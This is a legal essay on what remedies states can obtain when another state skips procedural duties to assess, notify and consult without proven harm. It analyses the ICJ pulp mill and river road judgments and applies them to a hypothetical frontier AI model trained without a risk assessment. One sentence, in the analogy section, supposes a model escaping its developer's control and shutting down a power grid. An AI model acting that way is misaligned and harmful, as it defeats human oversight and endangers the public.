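# Remedies for procedural breaches without proven harm, and whether procedural duties can restrain AI development

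## Procedural duties, substantive duties and what follows when a state breaks them

Under international law, a state that plans or permits an activity that could seriously harm another state must first study the likely effects, tell the other state about them and discuss them with it. Lawyers call these duties procedural because a state meets them by taking the required steps, whatever the outcome. A substantive duty concerns the activity itself or its effects. One example is the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, and a limit on a factory's emissions would be another.

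States sometimes skip required procedural steps without causing harm, or at least any harm that can be proven. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on such cases in 2010, over a pulp mill, and in 2015, over a road beside a river. Each time it declared that the state had broken its procedural duties but refused the stronger remedies that the neighbouring state had requested. Whether such duties could restrain the development of advanced AI depends partly on the legal consequences of a breach.

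In a hypothetical case, a company in state A trains a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability). Experts have warned that such a model could help criminals attack hospitals and power grids abroad. A's government knows about the training and lets it go ahead without assessing the risk or telling state B. The company finishes the model, and nothing goes wrong. What can B claim?

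### The duty of prevention

The duty of prevention, or no-harm rule, is part of customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding and does not depend on a treaty. An early source is a dispute over fumes that drifted from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, into the state of Washington. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another state, according to the summary in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research.

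The fullest written version of the rule is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. These Prevention Articles are not a treaty, but the ICJ has drawn on them. Article 3 requires the state of origin (the state under whose jurisdiction or control the activity takes place) to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

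The state owes due diligence, a standard of care that concerns its conduct and does not guarantee a result. The International Law Commission described it as the care one expects of a good government. The standard rises with the danger, so an ultrahazardous activity, which rarely causes harm but would cause grave harm if it did, calls for stricter policy and more vigorous enforcement. The standard also changes over time, so a government has to keep up with technology and science.

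A government also cannot measure its diligence only by its own usual practice. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they fall short. It would therefore be a weak defence for State A to say that it has no statute on AI.

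The duty applies only to a risk of significant harm, which means harm that is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The Prevention Articles also cover a low probability of disastrous harm, which is the risk many people who worry about frontier AI have in mind. The test is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. States must also make an effort to find out which activities carry such a risk, so A cannot defend itself by saying it never looked.

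### Assessment, notification and consultation

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of an activity's likely effects, made before the activity begins. Under Articles 6 and 7 of the Prevention Articles, a state must require its own prior authorisation for any activity the Articles cover, and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other states. Notification means telling those states about the risk, and consultation means discussing with them, in good faith, how to prevent the harm.

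Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* sets out the order in which these duties arise, as the ICJ put it in 2015. A state must first find out whether an activity risks significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out an EIA. If the EIA confirms the risk, due diligence may require the state to notify and consult the state that may be affected.

If notification depends on what an assessment shows, a state that never assesses may never come under the duty to notify, leaving B with one complaint instead of the three it expected. Brunnée finds the Court unclear on whether the sequence is strict, but thinks a strict sequence is the more plausible reading. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring a state to notify others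 when an assessment indicates a risk and also when it learns of the risk in some other way. But the Institute is a learned society whose resolutions do not bind states, and this one covers only harm to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace, not the harm B fears to its hospitals.

The International Law Commission wanted states at risk, such as B, to have a say in how the state of origin manages the danger, but stated outright that they could not veto the project. It added that failing to take preventive steps does not make the activity itself unlawful.

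### The analogy with AI

No international court has applied these duties to AI. Anyone who holds that A owed B an assessment is arguing by analogy with mills, dams and reactors. The analogy is weak in one respect, because the Prevention Articles cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. The International Law Commission set that limit to exclude harm from monetary or social policy, and illustrated it with stockpiled weapons. The limit allows for the danger that the stockpile may blow up, but not the danger that someone may fire the weapons in a war, because their use in war is not a consequence of stockpiling them.

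Training a model is also a physical process, but the harms B fears would mostly come from people misusing the finished model, so they look more like the war than the explosion. A model that escaped its developer's control and shut down a power grid by itself would be closer to the explosion.

The customary rule may reach further than the Commission's text. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That wording is not limited to physical harm. The closest test of a wider reading is cyber operations, where UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule and how much knowledge and harm are needed to trigger it. In 2021 a UN group of government experts declined to impose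 a duty on states to monitor all activity on their networks.

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025. Penelope Ridings, who leads that work, proposed in April 2026 to identify elements common to all fields, potentially including information technology. The example assumes that the duties bind A.

### A breach needs no damage

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) governs what follows when a state breaches its duties, but does not define the duties themselves. Shelton's *Remedies and Reparation* treats these articles as the starting point for any question of state responsibility.

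Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, whether an act or an omission, breaches one of its international obligations. A private company trained the model, and a company's acts are not as such the acts of the state, even the state where it is incorporated. A is responsible instead for its own failure to regulate. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy. In *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance similarly reads the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change to mean that inadequate regulation of private actors may itself be a breach.

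Article 2 does not mention damage, and whether a breach requires it depends on the obligation. If an obligation forbids causing harm, a state breaches it only by causing harm. If it requires precautions, a state breaches it by failing to take them, whether or not harm follows. Other obligations are simply promises to do something. For example, a state that has agreed by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by not enacting it, and no other party has to show a loss.

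The International Law Commission had a practical reason for leaving the question of damage to each obligation. The damage from fishing in the closed season or drawing too much water from a river may be distant or uncertain, but states may still want firm commitments in such fields because of their long-term interests. A's duty to assess is similar. A broke it by letting the training begin without an assessment, and the model's harmless record since then is no defence. Judges and scholars disagree on whether A also broke the substantive duty of prevention by doing so.

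### Cessation and non-repetition

A's new obligations arise with the breach, whether or not B protests. Under Article 30, A must cease a wrongful act that is still going on, provided the rule it is breaking is still in force. The second condition was not met in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, between New Zealand and France. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in Auckland. France had agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but let them leave early. New Zealand asked for their return, but the tribunal refused to order it because the three years had run out and France's obligation had ended with them.

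For B, cessation would mean that A must now make the assessment it skipped and, if the assessment confirms a risk, open the talks it avoided. A would reply that the breach ended when the training did. B would answer that the company is still running the model and that nobody has yet studied the danger. Article 30 also covers a state that has broken an obligation several times and may do so again, which helps B if A keeps approving training runs without assessing their risks. Cessation also has an advantage over restitution because A cannot avoid it by arguing that the burden is disproportionate.

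B could also ask for assurances or guarantees of non-repetition. An assurance is normally a verbal promise, while a guarantee requires more, such as preventive measures. A state owes them only if the circumstances require them, and the International Law Commission regarded them as rather exceptional.

The ICJ's 2001 judgment in *LaGrand* is a useful precedent because it concerned a procedural duty. The United States had failed to inform detained German nationals of their right to contact their consulate. Germany asked for an assurance that this would not happen again, and the Court held that the United States had already met this request by committing to specific compliance measures. Similarly, B might obtain a promise from A to assess future models, and A would choose how to do so.

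### Injury, damage and reparation

Reparation concerns what the breach has already done. Article 31 requires the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. Under the standard set in the *Factory at Chorzów* case of the 1920s, over a German-owned factory that Poland had seized, reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences" of the act.

Injury is a wider term than damage. Damage is a loss, such as a wrecked ship, a polluted field or a person's grief. Article 31 defines injury as including any damage, material or moral, and the International Law Commission understood it to include the affront of the breach itself, even if the injured state has lost nothing material. B suffers this kind of injury when A withholds an assessment that B was legally entitled to expect.

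The term "moral damage" is easy to misread because it has two meanings. Moral damage to a person, such as pain or bereavement, can be valued in money, and a state can claim compensation for it on behalf of its nationals. When the term refers to a state, it means the affront to that state, for which no compensation is due.

The definition excludes the abstract concerns of a state that the breach does not individually affect, so B must show that the model put B at risk. Some duties, however, are owed to all states. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that the ICJ included the duties to protect the climate among them, and even a state without an injury of its own may ask for assurances of non-repetition when such a duty is breached. Nobody has established that a duty to assess AI is owed to all states.

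B must also connect its injury to the breach. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, pointed out in his *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (2026) that the ICJ's climate opinion required causation for reparation but not for responsibility in the abstract. B can therefore prove that A broke the law without showing that the breach had any effect, but it may then obtain little reparation.

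Reparation takes the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction, or a combination. Restitution has priority in principle. Under Article 35, the responsible state must re-establish the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Restitution can include reversing a legal act, such as an administrative decision. B might therefore ask A to withdraw its permission, or even to make the company delete the model, since the model did not exist before the breach.

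The International Law Commission addressed this kind of claim in its commentary on Article 34. When a state breaks a procedural obligation that conditions the use of its substantive powers, restitution should not give the injured state more than it would have had if the obligation had been performed. If A had performed its obligations, it would have assessed the risk and, if the assessment confirmed it, warned B and held talks. A could still have gone ahead after that, so an order to delete the model would give B a veto that it does not have under the law.

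Compensation under Article 36 covers financially assessable damage, including loss of profits where the claimant can establish it. It is limited to such damage because its purpose is to make good an actual loss, and the International Law Commission ruled out any punitive or exemplary element. If B has lost nothing, a court has no sum to calculate, and any amount it awarded would be punitive.

B has the best chance of recovering money that it spent because of the breach. When Cosmos 954, a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite, came down on Canadian territory in 1978, Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the radioactive debris. The Soviet Union eventually agreed to pay 3 million Canadian dollars, about half the claim, without admitting a legal obligation. In other cases, states have recovered reasonable expenses for preventing pollution. If B heard of the model late and rushed to secure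 its hospitals' networks, it could try to claim the cost. But it would have to show that A's silence caused the expense, and B might have spent just as much after a timely warning.

A claim for officials' time is weaker still. In the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea awarded 2,123,357 US dollars plus interest after Guinea wrongfully arrested a ship. It refused to add compensation for the time the flag state's officials had spent on the affair, because dealing with such matters was part of their normal functions.

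B is left with satisfaction, the remedy for injury that restitution and compensation cannot make good. Under Article 37 it may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, an apology or some other suitable act, but it must not be humiliating or out of proportion to the injury. One of its most common forms is a court's declaration that the state acted unlawfully. The standard example is again *Corfu Channel*, where the ICJ declared that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines from Albanian waters after the explosions. The court called this declaration, the only remedy Albania had asked for, "in itself appropriate satisfaction".

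Tribunals can go beyond a declaration. In *Rainbow Warrior*, the arbitrators also recommended that France pay 2 million US dollars into a fund for friendly relations between the French and New Zealand peoples. B might likewise seek an official inquiry into why A made no assessment, but the most likely result is a declaration.

### Consent to the Court's jurisdiction

B may have good claims but no court that can hear them. The ICJ decides a dispute between states only if both have consented. States can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court, or by making a declaration under Article 36 of the Court's Statute that accepts its jurisdiction in advance, often with reservations. The United States gave notice in 1985 that it was ending its declaration, and China has none in force. A state suing either of them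 over a frontier model would need a treaty clause that covered the matter, or the defendant's agreement.

Once the Court has jurisdiction over a dispute, it needs no further consent to decide on remedies, as it held in *LaGrand*. If the Court lacks jurisdiction, A is still legally obliged to stop and to repair, but B has to press for this by other means. The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned, as it did on climate change. Such an opinion clarifies the law but does not bind A.

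## What the Court found and refused in the pulp mill and river road cases

State B would base its claim against A on the ICJ's 2010 and 2015 judgments. The Court granted only a declaration in both cases, but its reasoning differed, and part of that reasoning depends on a treaty that A and B do not have.

### Two mills at Fray Bentos

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries signed a treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, which created a joint river commission and a timetable for works that could affect the river. A state planning such works must first inform the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether they might cause significant damage to the other state. If the commission decides they might, or reaches no decision, the planning state must notify its neighbour and send the technical data. The neighbour has 180 days to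 reply. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to agree, after which either can take the dispute to the ICJ. This provision gave the Court its jurisdiction.

Two companies planned to build pulp mills near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos. The Spanish company ENCE had set up one of them, CMB, and a Finnish company had set up the other, Botnia. The dates in the table come from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010).

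| Event | CMB (ENCE) mill | Botnia mill |
|---|---|---|
| The river commission asks Uruguay for documents | 17 October 2002, and three more times in 2003 | 16 November 2004 |
| Uruguay grants the initial environmental authorisation | 9 October 2003 | 14 February 2005 |
| Argentina receives the assessment | 27 October and 7 November 2003 | Between August 2005 and January 2006 |
| Uruguay authorises the first work on the site | 28 November 2005 | 12 April 2005 |
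| Outcome | ENCE gives up the site on 21 September 2006 | The mill opens on 9 November 2007 |

On 20 April 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, to notify and to negotiate. Uruguay had to inform the commission before granting an authorisation, but it had sent only a public summary about CMB's mill and nothing about Botnia's. Argentina should have received the full assessments through the commission before Uruguay decided, but it got them afterwards. Uruguay had also authorised construction while the two governments were still negotiating, which the treaty did not allow.

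Uruguay argued that the companies had told the commission about their plans. The Court replied that the duty fell on the state, and that information from private sources could not replace official notice. If the same holds for AI, a developer's published safety report would not count as notice from A to B.

Uruguay also relied on a March 2004 understanding between the two foreign ministers on how to share information about CMB's mill. The Court accepted that two states may replace the treaty procedure by agreement, but Uruguay had never sent the information it promised. The joint group of experts that the governments set up in May 2005 did not help Uruguay either, because the Court held that Argentina had agreed to negotiate there without giving up its other rights under the treaty.

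Uruguay did have assessments of both mills, and its fault was in how it handled them. Argentina argued that the assessments were also inadequate, partly because they did not examine alternative sites or include any consultation of the people affected. The Court held that general international law now requires an EIA where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse effect across a border, in particular on a shared resource. But it found no general rule on what an assessment must contain, so each state decides that in its own legislation or when it authorises the project, as long as it takes due care. The Court rejected the complaints about sites and consultation, finding that Botnia had compared four sites before choosing Fray Bentos, and that a non-profit organisation working for one of the mill's lenders had held more than 80 interviews with people from both sides of the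 river.

### Who had to prove pollution

Argentina also claimed that Botnia's mill was polluting the river, in breach of Uruguay's substantive duties under the treaty. It argued that because the treaty took a precautionary approach, Uruguay had to prove the mill was harmless, or at least share the burden of proof equally. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It held that a state that asserts a fact must prove it, whether it is the claimant or the defendant. Precaution may be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but it does not reverse the burden of proof.

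The Court added that a defendant should cooperate by providing evidence it holds. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to the facts about the mill's waste water. The Court disagreed because Argentina had produced a good deal of its own data and had access to Uruguay's.

The mill had been running for almost two years when the hearings opened in September 2009, so the judges could consider measurements as well as predictions. On 9 January 2008 the waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated and similar compounds, against a limit of 6. But the permit allowed averaging over a year, and the Court wanted convincing evidence of a lasting problem before it would find a breach. Phosphorus in the river also exceeded Uruguay's own water quality standard, though the river had carried a great deal of phosphorus before the mill opened. By Uruguay's undisputed figures,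 the mill added about 15 tonnes a year to a total of about 19,000, or less than 0.1 per cent.

Other claims failed because Argentina had probably misread the evidence or could not connect it to the mill. Argentina cited an average of 3.8 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre, well below the required minimum of 5.6. Uruguay answered that the figure measured oxygen demand rather than dissolved oxygen, and Argentina's own monitoring described oxygen levels as normal for the river. Argentina's scientists also found a fish with high levels of dioxins. Uruguay pointed out that the species migrates long distances and that many other factories operate along the river, and the Court saw no clear evidence linking the dioxins to the mill.

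The Court concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. In the formal ruling, this conclusion about proof became a finding that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties, and the Court relied on that finding when it decided on remedies. The burden of proof therefore also affected what Argentina could obtain for the procedural breaches.

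The Court found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. The dissenter was the judge Uruguay had chosen for the case, as a state with no national on the bench may do. By eleven votes to three, the Court found that Uruguay had not broken its substantive duties, with Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma and Argentina's chosen judge dissenting. The Court unanimously rejected all the parties' other requests, so even the three judges who thought Uruguay had broken substantive duties voted for a ruling that left the mill standing.

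### Why the mill stayed

Argentina wanted the International Court of Justice to order Uruguay to end its wrongful conduct, dismantle the mill, pay compensation and guarantee that it would respect the consultation procedure in future. Uruguay had argued that a declaration would be enough if the Court found only procedural breaches. The Court agreed, and treated its finding of wrongful conduct as satisfaction for Argentina.

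The Court found nothing for Uruguay to cease because the breaches were in the past. Uruguay had acted wrongfully by approving construction before the negotiations ended. They ended on 3 February 2006, by which time both governments had declared them a failure, and the treaty did not forbid building after that. Botnia was still building the mill when Argentina filed its case three months later, and went on to run it for years, but on the Court's reasoning the mill itself was not the wrongful act.

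Argentina's request to dismantle the mill was a claim for restitution. Argentina argued that demolition was possible and would not be disproportionate. Uruguay had told the Court in 2006 that Uruguay alone should decide whether to build and so risk having to dismantle the mills later. It now replied that demolition would be strikingly out of proportion to the wrong.

The Court asked whether restitution suited the injury, given the kind of wrongful act that had caused it, though it could instead have weighed the cost of demolition against its benefit to Argentina. Uruguay had been free to build without Argentina's consent once the negotiation period expired, and the mill's operation had breached no substantive duty. Dismantling the mill was therefore not an appropriate remedy for the breach of procedural duties.

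This resembles the International Law Commission's comment on restitution for procedural breaches, since Uruguay could still have approved the mill if it had followed the procedure. But the comparison assumes that proper talks would have ended with the same mill in the same place. Earlier in the judgment, the Court had described notification as a way for states to negotiate the adjustments needed to avoid damage. When deciding on remedies, it did not consider what adjustments Argentina might have won.

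The outcome also shows that Uruguay risked little by going ahead. The Court held that a state may build "at its own risk" after talks fail. In practice, the risk was that Argentina would later prove a substantive breach.

Argentina's claim for losses in tourism and agriculture failed for the same reasons as its claim for restitution. The Court did not separately ask whether Uruguay's failure to consult had caused any loss. The Court had already excluded part of the tourism claim because it concerned bad smells from the mill, which the treaty did not cover.

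Uruguay lost its argument that, under two articles of the treaty, the proper reparation for pollution was compensation and not restitution. The Court found that these articles do not rule out other forms of reparation for procedural breaches. The circumstances of the case, then, were the reason Argentina failed to obtain restitution, and different facts under the same treaty might have led to a different result.

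The Court also refused to order guarantees of non-repetition. It presumes that states act in good faith, so it sees no reason to suppose that a state will repeat conduct the Court has declared wrongful. Only special circumstances justify an order, and the Court found none. Yet Uruguay had already repeated the conduct once. In October 2003, Argentina protested within days of Uruguay authorising CMB's mill, and sixteen months later Uruguay authorised Botnia's mill in the same way. The presumption seems to apply to a state's conduct after a judgment, even if the state had earlier repeated the conduct after a neighbour's protest.

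Uruguay wanted the Court to confirm its right to keep the mill running. The Court thought this had no practical significance, since it had already rejected Argentina's claims. But it held that Uruguay must continue to monitor the mill, and that both states must let the river commission do its own monitoring.

### A road without an assessment

The International Court of Justice's river road judgment, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River*, settled two disputes. In *Nicaragua v. Costa Rica*, Nicaragua sued over the road, which Costa Rica had built without an assessment. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had sent soldiers into Costa Rican territory and dug channels there. The Court joined the proceedings in 2013 and gave a single judgment on 16 December 2015.

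Costa Rica had also accused Nicaragua of failing to assess the dredging of the San Juan River. The Court rejected that claim because it found that the planned dredging carried no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica, so Nicaragua did not have to assess the dredging or notify Costa Rica.

The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but for much of its course the right bank is Costa Rican. In December 2010, two months after Nicaragua began work on the disputed land, Costa Rica started to build a road almost 160 km long, 108 km of which follow the river. Nicaragua feared that soil from the construction would wash into the water.

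No treaty like the River Uruguay statute applied, so the Court turned to customary law, which first required Costa Rica to find out whether the road risked significant harm to Nicaragua. Costa Rica's lawyers told the Court that the government had made a preliminary assessment and found no such risk. The Court accepted that a preliminary assessment could meet this requirement, but Costa Rica offered no evidence that it had made one.

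The Court then applied the test itself, judging the risk as it stood at the end of 2010 from the nature and size of the project and its surroundings. About half of the stretch along the river was completely new, and roughly half of the stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, in places within 5 metres. Almost a quarter of the road was to cross land that had been forest. Much of the road would run over slopes, and storms or earthquakes could make the erosion worse. The surroundings included internationally protected wetlands in both countries. The Court concluded that the project carried a risk of significant cross-border harm and that Costa Rica should have assessed it, regardless of how the road later affected the river.

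Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency. Nicaraguan troops had entered the disputed area, and Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate people living along the river. It argued that its own law exempted it from making an assessment in an emergency. The Court held that an exemption in domestic law does not affect a duty under international law. It also found no emergency that justified building at once, since the road would take years to complete and Costa Rica had declared the emergency only in February 2011, after work had started. The Court left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state. A might argue that it could, if it saw frontier AI as vital to its security.

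Costa Rica's later studies did not help its case. It produced an environmental management plan in 2012, a larger "diagnostic" assessment in 2013 and a follow-up in 2015. These examined the effects of the stretches already built and suggested ways to reduce them, but they did not evaluate the risk of future harm. An EIA has to come before the project so that the design can take account of it. A state must also monitor the effects during the project where necessary, but monitoring does not replace the earlier study. On this view, A could not cure its breach by testing the model after the company had trained it.

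The Court did not rule on whether Costa Rica should have notified and consulted Nicaragua. It could not determine this because Costa Rica had not done an EIA, according to the International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015). Costa Rica thus benefited from the sequence of duties that Brunnée discusses, because it avoided a finding on the later duties by skipping the first. Uruguay had no such advantage, because the 1975 treaty required it to inform the commission of any plan that might affect the river, before anyone had confirmed a risk.

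### At most 2 per cent of the sediment

Nicaragua also had to prove that the road had caused significant harm. Its experts estimated that 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment from the road reached the river each year. Costa Rica estimated 75,000 tonnes and considered even that too high. Costa Rica put the river's total sediment load at 12,678,000 tonnes a year, so Nicaragua's highest figure is just under 2 per cent of the total and Costa Rica's is 0.6 per cent.

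The International Court of Justice did not choose between the experts. Even on Nicaragua's numbers, the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment load, and the Court would not infer significant harm from so small a share when the load naturally varies widely. The Court also rejected Nicaragua's argument that any measurable effect is significant, in line with the International Law Commission's definition of significant harm as more than detectable.

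The Court also rejected Nicaragua's more specific claims. Nicaragua said the sediment forced it to dredge more, but it had no evidence of extra dredging, and it had begun the dredging programme before the road existed. It complained of "huge" deltas forming along the Costa Rican bank, but satellite images showed that at least two of them were older than the road. One of Costa Rica's own studies found effects on water quality and small aquatic animals in streams the road crossed. The Court accepted these findings for the streams but did not extend them to the San Juan, which is nearly 300 metres wide on average.

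Nicaragua's main problem was a lack of measurements from its own river. Nicaragua said that sampling would have been useless because nobody knew how much sediment the San Juan had carried before construction. Costa Rica replied that Nicaragua could have compared the water upstream and downstream of the works. The only measurements before the Court, taken by a Nicaraguan institute in 2011 and 2012, showed no significant effect from the road.

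A proper assessment in 2010 could have recorded the state of the river before work began. Costa Rica did not make one, which made it harder for Nicaragua to prove its case. The burden of proof can therefore favour the state that broke the rule. The unfairness was limited here because Nicaragua controlled the river and could have collected samples once it saw the bulldozers. B would be worse off than Nicaragua if only A and the company could examine the model.

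### What Nicaragua asked for and did not get

The International Court of Justice unanimously found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment. As in the mill case, it held that declaring the breach was the appropriate satisfaction.

Nicaragua asked the Court to order Costa Rica to cease all continuing wrongful acts that affected, or were likely to affect, Nicaragua's rights. The Court refused because the missing assessment was not adversely affecting those rights and was not likely to.

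Nicaragua also asked that Costa Rica restore the area as far as possible and pay for any remaining damage, including the cost of extra dredging. The Court described restitution and compensation as forms of reparation for material injury. It refused both because Nicaragua had not shown that the road caused it significant harm or that Costa Rica had broken any substantive duty. Nicaragua had also suggested that the Court appoint an expert or a committee to evaluate the harm, but the Court saw no need to do so because Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm.

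The Court also refused Nicaragua's more modest request for an order that Costa Rica undertake no further development in the border area without an appropriate EIA. The request was broader than the duty, which applies only to activities that carry a risk of significant cross-border harm, and the Court presumed that Costa Rica would comply. The Court did state in its reasoning that Costa Rica would have to assess any further works on the road that carried such a risk, and Costa Rica accepted this. Nicaragua could rely on that statement later, but it was not an order.

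The Court rejected the remaining requests by thirteen votes to three. The vote covered both countries' remaining requests in both cases, so it is not by itself a count of the judges who would have given Nicaragua more.

### The damage Nicaragua paid for

In Costa Rica's own case, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging three channels and stationing military personnel on its territory. Digging two of the channels also breached an interim order that the Court had made in 2011. The Court again considered a declaration sufficient for the non-material injury, but it required Nicaragua to compensate Costa Rica for the material damage.

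The two countries could not agree on the amount of compensation, so Costa Rica returned to the Court. Nicaragua had removed close to 300 trees and cleared 6.19 hectares of vegetation, according to JURIST's legal news report *UN court* (2018). The International Court of Justice's second judgment, *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018), was its first ruling on a claim for compensation for environmental damage. The judges held that such damage is compensable in itself if the claimant shows a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to the wrongful act.

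Costa Rica had asked for about 6.7 million US dollars plus about half a million in interest, while Nicaragua thought it owed no more than 188,504 dollars. The Court awarded 120,000 dollars for lost or impaired "environmental goods and services", such as trees, air quality and biodiversity, and 2,708 dollars for restoration. It awarded a larger sum, 236,032 dollars according to JURIST, for expenses Costa Rica incurred because of the unlawful activities. With interest, the total came to 378,890.59 dollars, about 5 per cent of the claim. Nicaragua paid it on 8 March 2018, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations.

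The International Court of Justice examined the expenses item by item. Costa Rica recovered the cost of certain monitoring flights and part of the cost of a dyke it had built to protect the wetland. It recovered nothing for the regular salaries of its officials, for a reason similar to the one the tribunal gave in the *Saiga* case. It also did not recover the cost of equipping and running two new police stations, because it had not set them up to monitor Nicaragua's activities.

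Costa Rica won compensation for a substantive breach and Nicaragua won none for a procedural one, but the type of breach may not by itself explain the difference, because Costa Rica could also prove what it had lost. Nor did Costa Rica have to show significant harm, since any unauthorised digging on its soil violated its sovereignty. Nicaragua, complaining of sediment from a road on the other bank, had to show such harm before it could claim anything. The joined case does establish that the Court will award quite small sums for proven damage, and that it counts the cost of monitoring a wrongdoer as part of the damage.

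Costa Rica also asked for guarantees of non-repetition, and it had better grounds than Argentina because Nicaragua had disobeyed a binding order of the Court by digging two more channels in 2013. The Court still presumed good faith and refused. It noted that Nicaragua had complied with a further order made later that year, and that the judgment had settled who owned the land. If disobeying the Court is not a special circumstance, B is unlikely to obtain a guarantee merely because A approved one training run without an assessment.

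### Which steps depend on the river treaty

Uruguay breached procedural duties in the 1975 treaty, which specified whom it had to inform, at what stage, and how long it had to negotiate. B would have to rely on customary law, as Nicaragua did, and start with the duty to assess. B could use part of the road judgment. In 2010 the Court had referred to industrial activities, but in 2015 it held that the underlying principle applies generally to proposed activities that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Both judgments concern environmental harm, however, so B would still have to argue for extending the duty to attacks on computer networks.

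The mill judgment's reasoning on cessation is also hard to apply to other cases. Uruguay's breach ended when the treaty's negotiation period did, but customary law sets no date after which a missed assessment stops being due. In the road case, the Court said that the breach did not adversely affect Nicaragua's rights, but did not say that it had ended. Article 30 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility does not make such an effect a condition. The Court's phrase closely follows the wording of Nicaragua's request, so it may only have been answering that request. A claimant that asked for the missing assessment itself might get a different answer.

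In refusing restitution in 2010, the Court relied on its reading that the treaty let Uruguay build without Argentina's consent once talks had failed. A consent requirement in the treaty would have undermined this reasoning. According to the Prevention Articles, which Uruguay cited, customary law doesn't give the neighbour a veto either, so A could probably make the same argument against B.

In 2015 the Court reached the same conclusion more quickly. To support its view that restoring the area would not be an appropriate remedy, it cited paragraph 271 of *Pulp Mills*, which records Uruguay's argument for a general rule that restitution is not appropriate where a state has broken only procedural duties. The citation may be a slip. The Court's own reasoning, in paragraph 275, is narrower and depends partly on the finding that Uruguay was free to build after the negotiations. The Court made no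 similar finding about Costa Rica. B should rely on paragraph 275 rather than paragraph 271, since it leaves room to argue that A was not free to proceed.

Compensation does not depend on the treaty in the same way. Argentina got no compensation because it proved no substantive breach, and Nicaragua got none because it proved neither a substantive breach nor significant harm. Neither judgment deals with a state that can prove a modest loss caused by the procedural breach itself, such as money spent on urgent precautions after a late warning.

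The presumption of good faith and the burden of proof are general rules, and both would work against B, but states can agree to change the burden. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court checked whether the 1975 treaty placed the burden equally on both parties and found that it did not, which suggests that the Court would have applied such a clause. A treaty on AI could go further and require the state of origin to show that a model is safe. B would then avoid the problem of proof that defeated Argentina and Nicaragua.

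## Whether failing to assess or consult is itself a failure to prevent harm

In both cases the Court refused the stronger remedies partly because it had found no breach of a substantive duty. That reason would disappear if failing to assess or consult were itself a breach of the duty of prevention. Judges have disagreed about this since 2010, and their opinions contain three accounts of how the duties relate. On the separation account, procedural and substantive duties serve the same purpose, but a state is responsible for each separately. On the due diligence account, assessing and consulting are part of what prevention requires, so a state that skips them breaches the duty of prevention. On the independent duty account, customary law contains a separate duty to assess, and a risk of harm is enough to trigger it.

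### The separation account

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that the river treaty's procedural and substantive duties were indivisible. The treaty's stated aim was the "optimum and rational utilization" of the river, and Argentina thought the two states could achieve this only by following the treaty's procedures, so a state that ignored them would automatically breach its substantive duties too. Uruguay agreed that the procedures served the substantive duties, but called them a means rather than an end. It asked the Court to rule on each kind of breach separately and to determine the consequences of each.

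The ICJ sided with Uruguay. It saw a "functional link" between the two kinds of duty, because substantive duties are often worded broadly, while narrower and more specific procedural duties help states carry out the treaty through continuous consultation. But it found nothing in the treaty to suggest that a state that breaches its procedural duties automatically breaches the substantive ones, or that it can meet the substantive ones just by following the procedures. A state can also breach only its procedural duties, if it skips the procedure and the project is later dropped. CMB's mill is an example, since Uruguay authorised it without proper notice and ENCE then gave up the site.

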